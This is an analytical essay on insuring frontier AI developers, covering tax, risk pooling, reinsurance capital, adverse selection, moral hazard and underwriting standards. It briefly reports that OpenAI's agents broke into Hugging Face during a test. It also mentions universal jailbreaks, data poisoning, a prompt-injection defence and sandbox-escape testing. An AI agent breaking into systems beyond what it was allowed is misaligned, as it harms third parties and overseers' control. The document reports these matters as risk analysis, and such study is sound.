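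The second is a minimum tax on large American companies that make deductible payments to foreign affiliates, including some reinsurance premiums. EY (2025) reports that a 2025 law set the rate at 10.5% from 2026 and cancelled a planned rise to 12.5%. Suppose an American insurer earns $100m and pays $60m of it as premiums to a Bermuda affiliate. It owes $8.4m of ordinary tax on the remaining $40m. The minimum is 10.5% of the full $100m, or $10.5m, so the insurer owes another $2.1m.

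Taxes for Expats' *BEAT tax* gives the main thresholds as $500m of average yearly revenue and payments to foreign affiliates equal to 3% of deductions. A $30m premium to a developer's own offshore captive would reach 3% only if the developer's deductions were $1 billion or less, so the largest developers would probably reach that threshold only if they also made other large payments to foreign affiliates. Premiums paid to an unrelated specialist do not count toward it.

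Bermuda introduced a corporate tax in January 2025. PwC's *Taxes on corporate income* (2026) gives the rate as 15% for businesses in multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750m. A law passed in December 2025 offers credits to insurers with real operations on the island, so some will pay less. A new specialist would be too small to owe the tax unless it belonged to a large group.

The global minimum tax, which many countries have adopted under an international agreement, is meant to tax large multinationals at a rate of at least 15% in every country where they operate. In January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt American-owned groups from two of its main charges. These groups still have to pay top-up taxes imposed by the countries where they operate (EY, 2026).

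Taxing Times (2017), a Society of Actuaries newsletter, describes rules that can also make American owners pay US tax immediately on a foreign insurer's income from covering its shareholders or their affiliates. The rules can apply once Americans own 25% of the insurer, and they would greatly reduce the tax benefit of an offshore insurer owned by the developers it covers. An American-owned foreign insurer can choose to be taxed as an American company instead, which also exempts it from the excise tax.

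### How much the specialist could save

The $30m premium consists of $10m for expected losses, $4m for expenses and $16m for investors, an 8% return for risking $200m. Adding $8m of investment income to the investors' $16m gives an average taxable profit of $24m. The table compares an American specialist with one in Bermuda, assuming that the Bermuda company pays the full 15% tax and that its owners owe no American tax on its profits as it earns them.

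| | United States | Bermuda |
|---|---|---|
| Average taxable profit | $24.00m | $24.00m |
| Corporate tax | $5.04m | $3.60m |
| Excise tax, 4% of $30m | $0 | $1.20m |
| **Total tax** | **$5.04m** | **$4.80m** |

The lower corporate rate saves $1.44m, but the excise tax offsets $1.2m of that. The remaining $0.24m is less than 1% of the premium, and running an office in Bermuda could easily cost more.

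The specialist could reduce the excise tax to $0.3m by having an American insurer sell the policy and pass the risk on as reinsurance. The saving would then be $1.14m, but the American insurer would want a fee, and a fee of 4% of the premium would use up the whole saving. A specialist too small to owe Bermuda's tax would avoid the full $5.04m and pay $1.2m in excise tax, for a net gain of $3.84m a year.

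Even that saving is small compared with the gain from pooling. Reducing the capital behind the cover from $1 billion to $200m saves $64m a year at 8%, almost 17 times as much. Tax might influence where a specialist sets up, but the tax saving is too small to justify creating one.

Society gains almost nothing from the move. In the Bermuda example, the US Treasury loses $5.04m of corporate tax and collects $1.2m of excise tax. Bermuda's government receives $3.6m, and the specialist's investors keep the remaining $0.24m.

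Lower taxes could produce a real benefit if they led insurers to hold more capital or sell more cover. R Street (2021), a free-market think tank, argued that taxing international reinsurers more heavily would raise American premiums, because those companies supply much of the capital for American risks. Milidonis and Grace found that tax-deductible catastrophe reserves could bring large gains, but they assumed that insurers would pass the whole saving on to customers. Brumbaugh and King noted that insurers might keep the money or buy less reinsurance, and that a tax break improves efficiency only if the market would otherwise provide too little cover.

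The market for AI liability insurance probably provides too little cover, since developers that could not pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against one. But a tax break for insurers would barely change that. In the earlier example, the developer with $300m in assets expected to lose $3m a year by keeping the risk. Even if all $5.04m of the specialist's tax were removed, the cover would still cost about $25m.

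## Pooling risks and the cost of capital

The specialist can offer $1 billion of cover for $30m a year because it holds only $200m of capital for each policy. That is enough only if its customers rarely suffer large losses in the same year.

### Why a pool needs less capital for each policy

An insurer holds capital to cover years when claims exceed expectations, so the amount it needs depends on how much claims vary. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between one year's claims and the average. Pooling doesn't change the average claim per policy, but it makes claims per policy vary less from year to year, because a bad year for one policyholder is often an ordinary year for the others.

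How much less depends on the correlation between losses, which is 0 when two losses are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For n equal risks, each with standard deviation s, and with correlation r between every pair, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) is:

**variance of the average loss = s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]**

The variance of the total loss contains n terms of s², one for each risk, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of risks. Dividing it by n² gives the variance of the average loss.

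The (1 − r) / n term shrinks as the pool grows, but the r term stays the same. With five unrelated risks, the standard deviation of the average loss is 45% of a single risk's. If r is 0.3, it is 66%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 55%.

Ordinary insurers can promise far more cover than they hold in capital because they pool losses that are mostly unrelated. Trout estimates that American property and liability insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover against capital of about $1.1 trillion, or between two and four cents of capital for each dollar of cover. The estimate is rough because it assumes that premiums average 2% to 3% of the cover. No insurer could operate with so little capital if all its customers' houses burned down in the same year.

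### Five developers in one pool

Suppose five developers each buy $1 billion of cover from a pool that holds $1 billion of capital. Each has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss, as before. If the losses are independent, there is a 95.1% chance that none of the five has a loss in a given year, a 4.8% chance that exactly one does, and about a 0.1% chance that two or more do. Ignoring premiums, the pool would run short only if two or more had losses.

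Each policy has $200m of capital behind it, which costs $16m a year at 8%. Adding $10m for expected losses and $4m for expenses gives a price of $30m, compared with $94m for an insurer that covers only one developer.

Pooling lets investors use $4 billion elsewhere, which saves $320m a year. Almost all of this saving is real. The pool is slightly less safe than five separate funds of $1 billion, and on average about $1m of the $50m in yearly claims would go unpaid.

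A larger pool would do even better. Twenty independent developers could share $2 billion with the same 0.1% chance of a shortfall, and each would pay $22m. However, there are fewer than 20 frontier developers.

If one event could strike all five members, full protection would need $5 billion, or $1 billion each. The price would return to $94 million and the saving would disappear.

The pool can lose most of its advantage even when shared events are much rarer than that. Suppose each developer still has a 1% chance of a loss, but 0.3 percentage points of it come from an event that hits all five. The correlation between any two developers is then about 0.3. By the formula, the standard deviation rises only from 45% to 66% of a single risk's, but the chance that claims exceed $1 billion more than triples, to 0.35%, and in most years when they do, the pool would owe $5 billion. Average unpaid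 claims rise from $1 million a year to about $12.5 million, a quarter of what members are owed.

| Pool | Capital per policy | Yearly price | Chance that claims exceed capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | $1,000m | $94m | 0% |
| Five, independent | $200m | $30m | 0.10% |
| Twenty, independent | $100m | $22m | 0.10% |
| Five, with a 0.3% shared event | $200m | $30m | 0.35% |
| Five, with the same shared event and full capital | $1,000m | $94m | 0% |

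The pool would need the full $5 billion to bring the chance of a shortfall back down to 0.1%, because the shared event alone has a 0.3% chance. A regulator might not require this much. European rules generally require enough capital to keep the chance of failure in any year to 0.5%, and the pool would meet that standard with $1 billion. It could keep charging $30 million, but people harmed in the shared event would in effect pay for part of the saving.

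### How independent are AI losses?

Nobody has enough claims from frontier developers to estimate how correlated their losses are. The best available evidence is about how losses could spread, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists several routes. Three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Agents from different companies also use many of the same tools and protocols, so one flaw can affect them all.

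The concentration on three providers is a much bigger problem for an insurer of businesses that use AI than for a pool of developers. Suppose an insurer sells $10m policies to 1,000 businesses. If 800 of them are split evenly among three providers, about 267 depend on each, and a single defect could cost the insurer up to $2.7 billion. In a pool of developers, the same defect would normally produce a claim from only one member, and the policy limit would cap it at $1 billion.

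Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building applications keep a second provider ready. A second provider helps if the first has an outage, but not once an agent has made a dosing error or a bad trade.

Weaknesses that developers' models share are a greater risk to a pool. Frontier developers use similar training methods, collect much of the same text from the internet and hire from the same small group of researchers. Some train models on the output of other companies' models, which can copy flaws along with abilities. Researchers have found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get around the safeguards of many models, and have shown that poisoned training data could compromise models from several companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI argued in its defense that every major lab had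 identified the same problem. If so, this may help OpenAI in court, but it suggests that similar agents at other labs could cause similar losses.

Courts could also make losses arrive together. A single appeal ruling that developers are liable for what criminals do with their models could turn five unrelated incidents into claims at once. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

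Losses may be less correlated for several reasons. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one model, so a weakness that all five share may still lead to a claim against only one developer. If the criminal used several models, a court might divide one $1 billion loss among their developers instead of awarding $1 billion against each, and the pool could pay the single loss in full. Developers also replace their models every few months, which removes some flaws before anybody exploits them. According to Trout and colleagues, attacks that work across the industry have so far been only proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss.

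Most small AI losses are probably close to independent across developers, but the largest probably aren't, because the events that could cost a developer $1 billion include attacks and failures arising from weaknesses that developers share. Holding only $200m per policy on the assumption that r is 0 would be hard to justify, because even a 0.3% chance of a shared event would make that assumption dangerous.

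The pool could protect itself by capping its total payout for any one event at $1 billion. The price could then stay at $30m, but if an event struck all five members, each would receive $200m instead of $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that insurers covering AI agents today similarly keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclude events such as large outages at model providers.

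### Setting AI losses against hurricanes

A global reinsurer can diversify AI risk in a way that no pool of AI developers can, because it already covers hurricanes, earthquakes and air crashes, which are largely unrelated to faults in AI models.

Suppose a reinsurer has $20 billion of capital and its yearly results have a standard deviation of $4 billion. The AI cover has a standard deviation of about $100m by itself. If S is the reinsurer's standard deviation, s is the AI cover's and r is the correlation between them, then:

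**combined standard deviation = √(S² + s² + 2rSs)**

If AI losses are unrelated to the rest of the business, adding the cover raises the reinsurer's standard deviation by only $1.2m. To keep its capital at five times the standard deviation, the reinsurer needs another $6m, which costs $0.5m a year. It could sell the $1 billion of cover for about $14.5m, less than half the price of the five-developer pool.

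If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation rises by $31m. The reinsurer then needs about $155m of extra capital, and the price rises to $26.4m. That is only slightly below the pool's $30m, but far below the $94m that an insurer covering a single developer would charge.

These prices are too low in practice. A standard deviation doesn't fully capture how skewed a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is, and a careful reinsurer would hold more than $6m against that risk. But the comparison explains why a company with many unrelated risks could take on one AI policy more cheaply than a company that sells nothing else.

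The correlation between AI losses and a reinsurer's other business is also worth examining. A lawsuit over one model's negligent medical advice would barely affect the reinsurer's other contracts. A defect that stopped thousands of companies from operating would lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and perhaps property policies. An AI-enabled pandemic would also affect life and health insurance, and the reinsurer might find that it had covered the same event many times in different lines of business.

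The attacks of September 11, 2001 produced claims on property, aviation, life and workers' compensation insurance, which insurers had treated as largely separate lines. Trout and colleagues put the total economic cost at about $150 billion in today's money. They describe how insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. They warn that an AI catastrophe could have a similar effect on companies that depend on AI cover.

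A catastrophe could reduce the reinsurer's assets as well. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. An accident that frightened investors away from those companies could force an insurer to pay claims from a portfolio that had just lost value. Insurers with no AI policies would also lose money on their investments.

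Investment losses can shrink the industry's capacity quickly. Aon (2025) found that global reinsurance capital fell 15% in 2022, mainly because of unrealised losses, which are falls in the value of assets reinsurers still own. Those losses came largely from bonds, whose prices fell as interest rates rose. After an AI disaster, however, frightened investors might buy government bonds and push their prices up. A reinsurer could reduce its risk of investment losses by holding short-term government debt and few technology shares, though it would give up some investment income.

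### Why diversified shareholders might not want insurance

Pooling lowers the price of cover, but shareholders can also pool risks themselves. Someone with shares in 500 companies loses very little if one of them has to pay $1 billion. *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Mayers and Smith, 1982) starts from this point to ask why large companies buy insurance. Dislike of risk explains why a family insures its house, but not why a company with thousands of diversified owners buys insurance.

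A pension fund that owns 1% of a developer and 1% of its insurer is no safer when a possible loss moves from the developer to the insurer, because it bears 1% of the loss either way. It also bears 1% of the $4m in expenses.

Mayers and Smith gave other reasons for companies to buy insurance, but some of them are weak for frontier developers. Insurance can prevent a bankruptcy and the legal fees and disruption that come with it. But Seigfreid, in *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, notes evidence that these costs grow more slowly than the size of the company, so the richest developers gain least from avoiding them, relative to their size. Insurers may also be better at handling claims, which Mayers and Smith used to explain why companies sometimes buy liability cover for accidents that have already happened. This benefits companies with frequent claims most, and a developer that insures only against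 rare catastrophes would have few.

Other people with a stake in the company have better reasons to want insurance. An employee whose savings are mostly in the developer's shares cannot spread the risk as a pension fund can. Lenders often require insurance, and a cloud supplier that has built data centres for one developer might want the same protection. If these people demand higher pay or better terms for bearing the risk, insurance can save the shareholders money.

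Insurers can also watch over managers, which may be the best of these reasons for an AI developer if the insurer understands the technology.

Companies may also insure because new capital becomes expensive when they need it most. A developer that has just caused a disaster may have to sell shares at a low price, so it can make sense to arrange the money beforehand. This is the main financial reason for a developer with diversified shareholders to insure against a very large loss. But the insurer must also find new capital after a disaster, and it charges for that possibility in advance.

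In theory, insurers should buy the most reinsurance against their largest catastrophe losses and pay a price close to the expected claims, because investors can spread those losses widely. Kenneth Froot found in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (2001) that most insurers had bought relatively little cover for the largest events. Premiums were high compared with expected losses, especially just after a catastrophe. *The Limited Financing of Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1997) adds that many insurers did not have enough capital to survive even a medium-sized disaster, so a lack of need does not explain why they bought so little.

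Froot considered eight explanations and found two most convincing: capital did not flow easily to reinsurers, and established reinsurers had enough market power to keep prices up. Froot and O'Connell (1997), in *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, examined data on a large share of American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994. They concluded that market power could not fully explain the high prices and that reinsurers' high cost of capital played an important part.

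This problem would be acute for the five-developer pool. It has a 4.9% chance each year of at least one full loss, or about once in 20 years, and a single loss would use up all its capital. Premiums after expenses are $130m a year, so even with no further claims and no payments to investors, the pool would need almost eight years to rebuild $1 billion. It would have to either find new investors just after an AI disaster, when they would probably demand much more than 8%, or leave its members without dependable cover. A global reinsurer that lost $1 billion on AI could keep operating with the rest of its capital.

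### How much money insurers have

Reinsurers have much more capital than they did when Froot studied them. Aon puts global reinsurance capital at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, as Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reports in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*. Of this, $144.5 billion is alternative capital, which investors such as pension funds supply through catastrophe bonds and similar contracts instead of buying shares in reinsurers. Gallagher Re, which measures capital differently, puts the global total at $688 billion. American property and liability insurers had $1.30 trillion in capital, up from $1.13 trillion a year earlier, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). That total includes American reinsurers, so adding it to the global figure would count some capital twice.

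| Source of money | Amount | What else may need it |
|---|---|---|
| US property and liability insurers | $1,300 billion | Claims on all their other policies |
| Reinsurers worldwide | $800 billion | Hurricanes, earthquakes and other covers |
| Anthropic's cash and investments, with its share sale | About $211 billion | $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases |
| Largest liability programmes for one company | Up to $20 billion | Nothing outside that programme |
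| Five-developer pool | $1 billion | Up to $5 billion of claims |

Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. That is 2.5% of global reinsurance capital. Verisk estimates that natural catastrophes cost insurers an average of $171 billion a year worldwide. Insurers therefore have enough money to pay a $20 billion AI claim.

Reinsurers are willing to risk only a small fraction of their capital on one event. If every reinsurer were prepared to lose 2% of its capital in a single AI catastrophe, the total available would be $16 billion. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that much larger ones would be almost uninsurable without government help.

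Intelligent Insurer's *Reinsurers struggle to deploy record $688bn capital* (2026) describes an industry with more money than it can easily use, so a shortage of capital is a poor explanation for the current lack of AI cover. Aon put reinsurers' average return on equity at 15.5% in the first half of the year, well above what their shareholders required. Reinsurers therefore have good reason to look for new kinds of risk. Their continued caution about frontier developers suggests they worry that losses would occur together and that nobody knows the odds.

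### When the developer has more money than its insurer

Anthropic could pay a $1 billion claim with less than 0.5% of its $211 billion, which is more than 200 times the pool's capital. The policy would not make Anthropic's promise to pay victims more credible, because the insurer would be financially weaker than Anthropic.

Some developers are also well diversified already. Alphabet can offset a loss on its Gemini models with profits from advertising, much as a reinsurer can offset an AI loss with hurricane premiums in a year without hurricanes. An accident that damaged Alphabet's reputation could reduce those profits too, but most people would probably keep using its search engine. A pool that covers only AI liability offers Alphabet less diversification than it has on its own.

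The specialist does have one financial advantage, which is that a pool holding government bonds would still have its $1 billion after an accident, when a developer's wealth could fall sharply. This would matter for Anthropic only if it lost or spent more than 99% of its cash and investments, because until then it would have more money than the pool.

Smaller developers have more to gain from a pool, but they need the larger ones to join. If the three richest of the five developers stayed out, the other two would have to support the same $1 billion of capital, or $500m per policy, and the price of each policy would rise from $30m to $54m. A developer with $300m in assets expects to lose only $3m a year without insurance, so it would be even less likely to buy at the higher price.

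## Who knows the risk better, and who can reduce it

The pool's $30m price assumes that each of the five developers has a 1% chance of a large loss each year and that the insurer knows this. Real developers differ in how careful they are, and each knows more about its own models than an outsider does. An insurer that can't tell them apart will charge some the wrong price, and cover that pays for every accident may make accidents more likely.

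### What a reinsurer learns from many insurers

Suppose an insurer has 500 policy-years of data on a loss that affects 1% of policies a year. It has seen about five losses but could easily have seen three or seven by chance, so its estimate of the frequency is uncertain by about 45%. A reinsurer with the records of 20 such insurers has seen about 100 losses, and its estimate is uncertain by about 10%. If each adds a margin equal to its uncertainty to an expected loss of $10m, the insurer adds $4.5m and the reinsurer $1m. The reinsurer has this advantage only if the risk stays roughly the same while the records accumulate.

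Pooled claims can also show how to prevent losses. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began studying confidential claims together in the Closed Claims Project. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices, and that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment also improved over those years, so the project accounts for only part of the fall in deaths.

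Hurricanes and earthquakes produce claims too rarely for reinsurers to estimate the risk from past claims alone, so they use catastrophe models. These simulate thousands of possible events and estimate the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers. AI has no mature equivalent, and according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks even basic inputs, such as how many AI agents rely on the same few model providers.

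### Who has that view of AI

A frontier developer can examine a model's internals, read logs of attempted misuse and test unreleased systems. It also sees how thousands of businesses use its models, including which of them have switched off content filters and how often its safeguards block their requests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain this information from developers and use it to price cover for those businesses. The developer is therefore the party with the reinsurer's broad view of the risks of companies that use AI.

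Insurers know more about what happens after an accident. They have decades of experience with the costs of data breaches, copyright suits and negligent advice, and much of it applies when software makes the mistake. They know less about how well their customers control AI. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

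Nobody yet has a broad view of the risks behind the developers' own liabilities. Each developer sees its own near misses and few of its competitors'. A specialist that insured all five could see everyone's, but only if the developers reported them honestly, and each has good reason to hide a near miss from the company that sets its premium.

### When the riskiest developers are keenest to buy

Adverse selection occurs when buyers know their own risk and the insurer doesn't, so the riskiest buyers tend to be the keenest on insurance. Frontier models that look similar from outside can differ a great deal. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of comparable ability and got very different results, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

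Suppose four of the five developers are careful and one is not. Each would pay up to $22m a year more than its expected losses, perhaps because its customers insist on proof of cover.

| | Each careful developer | The risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $1 billion loss | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected loss | $5m | $30m |
| Most it would pay | $27m | $52m |
| Price if the insurer can tell them apart | $25m | $50m |
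| Price if it cannot | $30m | $30m |

All five developers would buy cover at accurate prices, but the four careful ones leave if the price is a uniform $30m. The insurer then has one customer and no pool, so it must charge $30m for expected losses, $4m for expenses and $80m for capital. The risky developer won't pay the total of $114m, so nobody has cover.

A legal requirement to insure would keep the careful developers in the pool, but each would pay $5m a year too much and the risky one would pay $20m too little.

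Adverse selection is weaker if the risky developer doesn't know that it is risky. Trout suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also most underestimates rare disasters. That company would think $30m too expensive and stay out. This would benefit the insurer, but the insurance wouldn't pay for any harm the company caused.

### When cover weakens care

Moral hazard is the loss of caution that comes from having somebody else pay. The $2m testing programme from the earlier example halves the chance of a loss, which saves a rich, uninsured developer $5m a year. A developer with full cover at a fixed premium saves none of that $5m, so it has a financial reason to stop testing.

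A deductible restores some of the incentive. If the developer pays the first $400m of any loss, halving the chance of a loss saves it an average of $2m a year, just enough to pay for the programme. But a developer with only $300m in assets cannot pay a $400m deductible. The insurer then has to reward the testing directly by taking at least $2m off the premium, so it has to check that the tests took place and were any good.

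Insurers can also make precautions a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues describe one candidate for AI agents, the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email then cannot steal private data, because an agent that can read the email and see the data has no way to send it out.

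If the developer breaks such a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay. That possibility is a strong threat to a company that could go bankrupt, but refusing to pay also leaves the victims without the money the insurance was supposed to provide. A law that required insurance to protect victims would have to make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

A developer with liability insurance still has some incentive to prevent disasters, because if it caused one, it would lose customers, face regulators, and owe any damages above its policy limit.

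### Storage tanks and reactors

The most careful measurement of whether insurers reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. From the late 1980s, American owners of underground fuel tanks had to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered every owner for the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

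Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other states. That amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400m to clean up.

Premiums gave owners a reason to choose safer tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 extra and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Some insurers refused to cover old bare-steel tanks.

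The study is good evidence that pricing by risk works better than charging everyone the same. It doesn't show that insurance works better than no insurance, because it compared insurance with a generous state fund that had given owners almost no reason to prevent leaks. Tanks are also much easier to assess than AI models. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, and can use data on thousands of leaks to estimate how those affect the risk.

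*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that tank insurance can succeed where fines do not, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt. The developer with $300m in assets can escape them the same way.

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, since it has few operators and very large possible losses. Nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants and support an industry body that reviews operators. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold, according to Trout. However, government inspectors worked at the same plants throughout, and no neighbouring country ran identical reactors without insurers, so the insurers' contribution to the improvement is unknown.

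### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument from cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the main case against relying on insurers. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue it did little to make computer systems safer.

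Insurers had little data on cyberattacks because victims often kept them secret, and the data they had soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge how well a company protected itself. Most relied on questionnaires, which can record that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but not that the company forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Better inspections cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor that asked fewer questions. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little.

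Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. The lawyers they supplied afterwards sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the records. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour with AI, including "symbolic safeguards" that help in court but do little else. They except risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, they prefer laws that require companies to test their systems and report incidents.

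Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic, but about whether insurers will supply the cover that businesses need. Insurers could do that without making anybody safer.

### Replies to the cyber argument

Trout replies, in part, that cyber insurance has improved. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and they broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make the practice standard. Trout and colleagues add that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that premiums depend only on revenue and industry.

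The evidence that cyber insurers reduce losses is weaker. During the ransomware surge, the gap in claims as a share of premiums between the best and worst quarter of cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. A German survey found that losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Unlike the tank study, neither figure separates prevention from selection. An insurer can get good results by choosing customers who were already careful, and careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Cyber insurance can also encourage crime, because attackers know that an insured victim can afford a ransom.

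Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none, because a company still pays more when it does more of a risky activity. But the largest developers have so much revenue that even a $200m premium would not slow them down.

Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about mass-market AI policies, but their argument is less convincing for a specialist insurer with five customers, because frontier developers are few and their policies would be large. A cyber insurer that earns $5,000 from a small business cannot spend $50,000 inspecting it. For a specialist with a $1 billion policy, cutting the yearly chance of a full payout by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected $1 million a year, enough to pay several engineers. Competition could still make the inspections unworkable if a rival offered the same cover without them.

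In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares insurers with the licensed auditors that several American bills would use to check developers. Developers would choose and pay those auditors, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. By contrast, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims. Weil also proposes that insurers reassess a developer whenever it starts a major new training run, releases a model's weights publicly or finds abilities beyond those already tested.

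### What underwriters can check in 2026

Most insurers don't yet inspect AI closely. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, which CSIS describes as regulating "by withdrawal". The few insurers that explicitly cover AI can draw on published standards, tests and incident records.

Trout and colleagues compare four standards:

| Standard | Publisher | Updates | Test results |
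|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Every several years | Must test, no required score |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Every several years | Testing recommended |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Must test, no required score |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Quarterly | Must reach set scores |

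ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, while AIUC-1 names specific safeguards against them and makes certification depend on outside tests. AIUC-1 compares well for an underwriter's purposes, but AIUC employs the comparison's lead author. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict and also describe AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than the others.

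Underwriters can use two main kinds of test to set a price. Performance evaluations run a system through realistic tasks and count its failures, which gives a rough frequency. In red-teaming, experts attack the system to see how much damage they can make it do, which helps estimate the size of a loss. If a customer-service agent gives harmful advice in 2 of 10,000 test conversations and will hold a million a year, the insurer can expect about 200 failures a year and estimate the cost of each from similar mistakes by human staff. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, which would be a reason to use tests designed for AI. The claim comes from Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell such evidence to underwriters.

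Incident databases are less useful for pricing, because public ones rarely record what an incident cost. AIUC combined several sources and found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

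All of this suits a bank or hospital that uses AI better than it suits a frontier developer. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that build the underlying models. A specialist would need to know whether a model can break out of a test environment or help someone make a weapon, and would depend on tests by the developer and by outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Testing also carries risks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

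### How quickly claims data ages

Trout and colleagues argue that no insurer can rely on private claims data for a lasting advantage in insuring AI. The length of task an agent can finish without help doubles about every four months, so it grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. By the time an insurer has settled a year's claims, its customers are using different models for different work. They conclude that insurers should pool their data and rely more on tests of current systems.

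If they are right, AI insurers will struggle to copy the reinsurer's usual advantage. The reinsurer with 100 recorded losses gained its precision by assuming that old losses resembled future ones. If only the last six months of records are still relevant, most of that precision disappears.

The argument is stronger for the frequency of losses than for the cost of each one. A new model may fail half as often as the last one, but a wrongful-death settlement will cost about the same. Large insurers with long records of court awards would keep their advantage in estimating that cost.

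The argument also favours AIUC's business, because an insurer that cannot trust old claims has more reason to pay for standards and tests. Four of the listed authors work for AIUC, although the paper's disclosure mentions three. Others work for Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali. Only Trout has endorsed every claim. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, discloses that Dattani, an AIUC founder, sits on METR's board and that Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. Still, the central point doesn't depend on trusting these authors, since Schwarcz and Wolff also expect AI loss data to go out of date quickly.

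### Would a specialist charge less than a generalist?

A specialist could study developers more closely than a global reinsurer would, but the reinsurer needs less capital to provide the same cover. In the earlier example, the reinsurer could charge between $14.5m and $26.4m for the $1 billion cover, depending on how closely AI losses followed the rest of its business. The specialist charged $30m, so its knowledge would have to be worth between $3.6m and $15.5m a year to make up the difference.

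Suppose the reinsurer knows little about AI and doubles the expected loss to be safe, adding $10m, while the specialist adds only $3m. The specialist's price is then $33m, and the reinsurer's is between $24.5m and $36.4m. The specialist is cheaper only when the reinsurer's price is near the top of that range. The specialist probably knows enough to choose customers better, but not enough to undercut a well-diversified reinsurer in most cases.

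The specialist could inspect developers and set prices while reinsurers supplied most of the capital. Insurers already use this arrangement with firms called managing general agents. An agent that earns a commission on every policy has the same reason to be lenient as Weil's auditors, so the reinsurers should make it pay part of each loss.

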